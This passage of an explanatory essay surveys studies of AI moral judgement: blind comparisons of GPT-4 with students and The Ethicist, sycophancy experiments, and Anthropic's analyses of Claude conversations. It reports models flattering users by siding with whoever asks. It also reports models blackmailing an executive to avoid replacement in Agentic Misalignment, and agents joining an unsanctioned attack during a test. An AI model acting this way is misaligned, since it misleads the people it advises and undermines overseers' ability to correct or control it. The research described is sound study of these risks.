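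Allen and his co-authors had doubts about their own proposal. Because the test seemed to reward talk rather than action, they considered showing the interrogator descriptions of what the person and the machine had done, without any clues to their identity. But a machine that consistently behaved better than people would be easy to identify and would therefore fail. They suggested a comparative test instead, in which the interrogator says whether one is less moral than the other, and the machine passes if it is not judged the less moral one.

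Human conduct may also be too low a standard, since people often act immorally and might not accept the same behaviour from a machine. DeBaets (2014), in *Can a Robot Pursue the Good?*, attributes this worry to Allen and his colleagues. It matters more for building good machines than for testing whether a machine's judgements are human. A bigger problem for such a test is that the interrogator's opinion decides the result. A machine could fail by defending a correct but unpopular view, while one that repeated what the interrogator already thought could pass, as could a well-spoken psychopath.

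### Blind ratings of moral explanations

In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) ran both kinds of test without the conversation. They asked 68 students on an introductory philosophy course to explain why each of ten acts was or was not wrong. Five were moral offences, such as robbing someone at gunpoint, and five broke only a convention, such as wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. Raters picked the best student answer for each act. GPT-4 answered the same questions, and the researchers kept its first answer each time.

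A representative sample of 286 American adults then read the answers in pairs. They compared each pair on ten qualities, such as which answer they agreed with more and which author seemed more virtuous, and could say they had no preference. Nobody had mentioned AI to them at this stage, and only seven guessed that a machine had written any of the answers.

Participants rated GPT-4 higher on seven of the ten qualities, including virtue, fairness and trustworthiness. They saw no significant difference in compassion, emotion or bias. For each quality, the researchers subtracted the number of pairs in which a participant preferred the student from the number in which she preferred GPT-4. If this difference is D and she always expressed a preference, she chose GPT-4 in

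(10 + D) / 2

of the ten pairs. The average D was 2.10 for agreement, 2.96 for intelligence and 1.17 for virtue, which would mean about 6.1, 6.5 and 5.6 pairs out of ten. GPT-4 therefore passed the comparative test, but by a modest margin.

The researchers next revealed that a chatbot had written one answer in each pair and asked participants to identify it. Four out of five participants were right about more than half the pairs, and the share who were right about a given pair ranged from 58% to 82%. GPT-4 thus failed the original test. Aharoni and colleagues suggest that the quality of its answers may have given it away, as Allen and his co-authors had feared. But 70% of participants mentioned word choice as a difference, and just as many mentioned length. GPT-4's answers averaged 405 characters, compared with 324 for the students' answers.

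Style may also explain the preference itself, as the published reply *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* argues. The robbery pair shows why this is plausible. The student wrote that the robber had hurt an innocent man, and GPT-4 wrote that he had violated the victim's "right to safety and personal autonomy". Both condemned the robbery, as almost anyone would, so participants were comparing the explanations, and GPT-4's more polished language gave it an advantage.

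### Advice from a newspaper's ethicist

*AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o's advice with a more demanding standard than first-year students. It used advice from Kwame Anthony Appiah, a philosopher at New York University who answers readers' moral questions in The Ethicist, a New York Times column. According to The Decoder, which covered an earlier version of the paper, 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas. They rated GPT-4o's advice slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's, and about equally nuanced. In a separate study by the same team, people also preferred a GPT model's moral explanations to those of a representative sample of Americans, though the differences were small.

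Some of these columns may have been in GPT-4o's training data. *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2026) avoided this by using 20 columns published after the model it tested, GPT-4, was released. The researchers also gave GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies to imitate, which should have reduced the differences in style. Their raters included 17 experts, mostly academics, along with some clergy.

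When participants scored single pieces of advice without knowing the source, GPT-4 and Appiah did about equally well. When they had to choose between the two, they picked GPT-4's advice 57% of the time (59.6% for the public, 55.5% for experts and 51.3% for business students). Only the public's preference differed significantly from an even split. Just 11 experts made these choices, so their result is weak evidence either way.

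The main experiment, with 642 members of the public, tested how much the source of advice matters. One group saw only the dilemmas and, when asked to choose between advice from a human expert and an AI, chose the AI in 27.4% of cases. A second group read both pieces of advice, labelled by source, and preferred the AI's in 46.8% of cases. A third group read the same advice without labels and preferred the AI's in 53.7%.

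The rise from 27.4% is hard to interpret because the question changed too. The first group said whom they would want to ask, and the others said which advice was more useful. The comparison between the second and third groups is much easier to interpret, since only the names differed. It implies that knowing the source lowered the share of people who found the machine's advice more useful by about seven percentage points.

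On four dilemmas, people liked the AI less after reading its advice. These dilemmas were less emotional than the rest (one was about moving unattended beach gear), and Appiah had told the reader plainly what to do, while GPT-4's advice was abstract. Meincke and colleagues offer these differences only as a possible explanation. If they are right, readers of advice columns sometimes prefer a clear answer to a list of considerations.

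In *A moral Turing test*, Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026) examined whether people believed an answer came from a human or a machine. They collected answers to 60 scenarios from 30 people and two models of the GPT-3.5 generation, then paid 153 other people a small bonus for each author they identified correctly. These judges were right 64% of the time with the older model and 71% with the newer one. Typos, length and the use of "I" affected their guesses.

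In the hardest dilemmas, such as the one about pushing a man in front of a trolley, the judges agreed with the newer model's answers more often than with people's. Yet overall they agreed less with answers they believed came from a machine, whoever had written them. They may have distrusted machines, or assumed that any answer they disliked came from one. Meincke and colleagues decided at random who saw the names, so their result shows that distrust of machines at least partly explains the lower agreement.

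### What a preference shows

In these experiments, readers who did not know the source generally liked machine moral advice at least as much as a professional's. This makes it hard to argue that people find such advice obviously inhuman or shallow. Sparrow could accept this result, because he thought an app might match a panel of ethicists and objected to such an app on other grounds.

High ratings do not establish that the advice is good. Maximilian Maier, who co-wrote the research on models' bias towards inaction, told PsyPost that compelling answers do not mean a model's advice is "actually more sound". Gary Marcus told Scientific American that such comparisons should be treated with caution because the questions sent to The Ethicist are so difficult. Aharoni and colleagues warn that models may produce what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called bullshit, speech meant to persuade without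 regard for whether it is true.

Another reason to discount the ratings is that fine-tuning rewards chatbots for giving answers people prefer, which is almost exactly what these experiments measure. We would expect that training to produce high scores whether or not the advice is wise. Appiah was not trained this way, although as a columnist he also has some reason to give answers his readers like.

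People who read bad advice may well follow it. Aharoni and colleagues cite research in which moral advice influenced people to a similar degree whether they thought it came from a model or a human adviser. Their own participants said they were fairly unlikely to ask a chatbot for moral advice, averaging 2.38 on a willingness scale from 1 to 5. Most had little experience of chatbots, so this 2024 figure is probably out of date.

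### Everyday conflicts

People usually ask chatbots questions about themselves. The nearest public equivalent is the online forum Am I the Asshole, where people describe a quarrel and strangers vote on who was at fault. *Normative Evaluation of Large Language Models with Everyday Moral Dilemmas* (Sachdeva and van Nuenen, 2025) compared seven models' verdicts with the forum's on more than 10,000 posts. The models differed substantially from the forum and agreed little with one another, though each was fairly consistent with itself.

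This result is worse than the near-perfect correlations for short scenarios, but more realistic, because a post about a quarrel runs to several paragraphs, leaves things out, and presents the writer's side. But disagreeing with the forum is not always a mistake, since its voters choose to be there and never hear from the other party either.

Errors that consistently favour the user are more worrying. They can arise from sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Myra Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. When forum voters had agreed that the writer of a post was in the wrong, the models still sided with the writer 51% of the time.

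The second figure needs care because if every post in a sample is one where the voters blamed the writer, a model can disagree with them only by being more lenient. Even a model that guessed at random would look sycophantic. *ELEPHANT* (Cheng and colleagues, 2025) used a better test, telling models the same story from both sides. In 48% of moral conflicts, the models told whichever party was asking that they were not in the wrong.

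Suppose a man reads his sister's diary and they both consult the same chatbot. If it assures him that he was only worried about her, and assures her that he had no excuse, then its verdict depends on who is asking. The asker's identity is no more relevant to whether he did wrong than the day of the week is in May's example about deceiving a spouse.

Models do not always flatter, however. Most of those that van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested turned against a man who insisted on his innocence. Cheng and colleagues compared the models with strangers, and friends or relatives might have been just as indulgent as the models. But most people know that their friends are biased in their favour, and may not expect this of a machine.

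Cheng and colleagues also tested how flattery affects people. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, some received sycophantic responses about a conflict and others received non-sycophantic ones. In one experiment, participants chatted live with a model about a real conflict from their lives. People who received sycophantic responses became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship, for example by apologising. They also rated these responses as better, trusted the model more, and were more willing to use it again.

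The experiments measured what people said they would do, and did not check whether they later apologised. They are still the best available evidence that users can rate worse moral advice more highly. Training a model on such ratings would make the problem worse. The finding also makes the blind comparisons with Appiah harder to interpret, because the raters were judging advice to a stranger, which could not flatter them. Someone who had written to the column herself might have preferred the machine's advice because it flattered her.

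### Values in real conversations

Laboratory dilemmas reveal little about which values come up when people use a chatbot for everyday tasks. For *Values in the Wild* (2025), Anthropic researchers examined 700,000 anonymised conversations that people had with the company's model, Claude, in February 2025. They kept about 308,000 in which Claude had to do more than supply facts, and used Claude itself to label the values in its replies. They identified 3,307 values, the most common of which were practical ones such as helpfulness, professionalism and transparency.

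Other values depended on the subject. Claude emphasised healthy boundaries when people asked about relationships, and historical accuracy when they asked about controversial events. It strongly supported the user's own values in 28% of the conversations, reframed them in 6.6% and strongly resisted them in 3%. It resisted mostly when users wanted something unethical.

This fits the view that models can recognise which considerations matter in a given situation. But the 28% could include flattery of foolish people as well as good advice to sensible ones, and the labels don't distinguish between them. Also, a company was studying its own product and used that product to help with the research.

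*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a later paper on Claude, examines how often 1.5 million conversations could have left users with distorted beliefs, or with values and actions that were not their own. In some conversations, Claude passed firm moral judgement on a person who was not there to give their side. In others, it wrote whole personal messages that users apparently sent unchanged. Severe cases made up fewer than one in a thousand conversations, but were more common when people discussed relationships. Users tended to rate the riskier conversations more highly, which agrees with Cheng's experiments.

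Sparrow's Adam, who let an app decide about his father and slept soundly, now seems less of a caricature, though people like him seem to be rare.

### Stating a judgement and acting on it

The evidence so far is about what models say. Thomas and Hussain (2023), in *Moral Attribution in Moral Turing Test*, object that no version of the moral Turing test can measure anything else. A person can correctly say that it is good to help people without ever helping anybody. They argue that even the version that uses descriptions of actions has this problem, because a description cannot guarantee that the machine would perform the action in a real situation.

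People are often inconsistent in this way. For *From Jerusalem to Jericho* (1973), John Darley and Daniel Batson had 40 students training for the ministry walk to another building to give a short talk. On the way, each passed a man slumped in a doorway, coughing and groaning. Of the students with time to spare, 63% offered help, compared with 10% of those who thought they were late. Some were about to speak on the parable of the Good Samaritan, but this made no significant difference to whether they helped. Nearly all the students would presumably have approved of the woman who was late for her friend because she stopped for an injured stranger.

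Expertise in ethics does not seem to bring people's behaviour closer to their moral judgements either. *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust, 2014) found that 60% of the ethicists surveyed thought it morally bad to regularly eat the meat of mammals, compared with 19% of professors outside philosophy. But the two groups did not differ significantly in whether they reported eating meat at their last evening meal.

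Models have a similar gap. Yu and colleagues cite research on "moral hypocrisy", which found that models' judgements of particular cases do not always match the abstract principles they endorse. That research compared only statements, but *Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch and colleagues, 2025) tested actions by giving 16 models control of email accounts at fictional companies. Many blackmailed an executive who planned to replace them, and some did so after writing in their reasoning that it would be unethical. The researchers had deliberately left the models few other options, and all of those models are now old. But in July 2026, according to METR, hundreds of OpenAI agents joined an unsanctioned attack on another company's systems during a test.

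A machine that is inconsistent may still be making moral judgements. People do not conclude that the students who hurried past the man had no moral views. They take such views to be sincere partly because of how people respond after failing to act on them. A student who realised what he had done might feel ashamed, go back to look for the man, or stop the next time. These responses are part of being answerable for an action, and they also help bring his conduct closer to his principles.

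A model may apologise as soon as somebody points out what it did, but the apology is only another statement, and a sycophantic model would apologise even for things it was right to do. Unless its developers retrain it or its harness keeps a record, the episode will not affect the next task. The gap between moral opinions and conduct probably also has different causes in people and in models. The students were in a hurry, and the professors may have liked meat. A model's conduct in a long task depends partly on training that rewarded it for completing such tasks, while its moral opinions come largely from human writing and from ratings of its answers. Good advice about a quarrel is therefore weak evidence of what the same model would do with access to somebody's email.
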